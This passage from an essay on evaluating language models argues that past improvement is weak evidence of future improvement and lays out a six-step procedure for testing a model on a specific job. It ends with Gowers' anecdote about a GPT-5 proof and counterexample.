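The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* criticised a related argument in the days of GPT-3. Enthusiasts expected the next, larger model to be meaningfully smarter, mainly because GPT-3 had been smarter than GPT-2. The post was right that one past improvement is thin evidence for another, but a weak argument can still have a true conclusion. The post's own forecast, that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning and that "little will come of it", turned out badly wrong, though besides making the models larger, developers also trained them to reason at length and gave them tools.

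A failure is more likely to be fixed when someone understands its cause and has a remedy. By 2022, researchers knew that models did better at arithmetic when they wrote out the steps, so it was reasonable to expect improvement once developers trained models to do this unprompted. There was less reason to expect a fix for failures that nobody could explain. Someone planning a five-year project should allow for better models, but someone who has to finish an analysis this month needs to know how often today's model makes mistakes in that kind of work.

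To measure how fast failures disappear, a researcher would have to list them in advance and retest every one later, including the ones nobody talks about any more.

### A short procedure

In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) named three hard problems in testing language models: results depend on the wording of the prompt, a test may not measure what its name suggests, and the model may have seen the questions before. Someone testing a model for a particular job can avoid the worst of these problems in six steps.

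1. Write down the date and the exact version of the model. Willison (2023), a software developer, complained that nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changes in "undocumented and mysterious ways every few months". Published results also go out of date, as the *PNAS* paper on language models in science did before it appeared.

2. Write down the setting, which means the full wording of the request, whether the model could write out its working, and which tools it had. Then test it in the setting in which you will use it. A chatbot's free version is a poor guide to a system that can run code, and the reverse is also true.

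3. Use many questions, and repeat some of them. Choose them by a rule, such as every tenth calculation from last year's project, decide beforehand what counts as correct, and keep all the results. If one error in a hundred would be too many, a few dozen right answers are not enough.

4. Change the questions. New names and numbers help to reveal memorised answers, but also change a condition that ought to change the answer. Include cases where the right answer is "no" or "none". A handful of composite numbers would have exposed the trouble with the prime-number test before anyone published it.

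5. Find out how people do on the same questions under the same conditions. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human ability, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, offer guidance on measuring the human side properly.

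6. Try the model on the real task, and count the time it takes to check and repair its answers. Compare the total, and the mistakes that slip through, with doing the work without it.

An episode Gowers recounts in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* shows why the last step needs honest record-keeping. He asked GPT-5 whether a certain set of functions was compact, and 22 seconds later it gave him a proof based on a lemma he had never heard of. He confirmed that the lemma existed and estimated that he had saved one to three hours. Then one of his research students pointed out that the condition he had asked about was too strong to be useful. Gowers asked about a weaker one, and GPT-5 quickly replied with a counterexample. It convinced him, and he began to doubt it only when he started writing about how useful the model had been.
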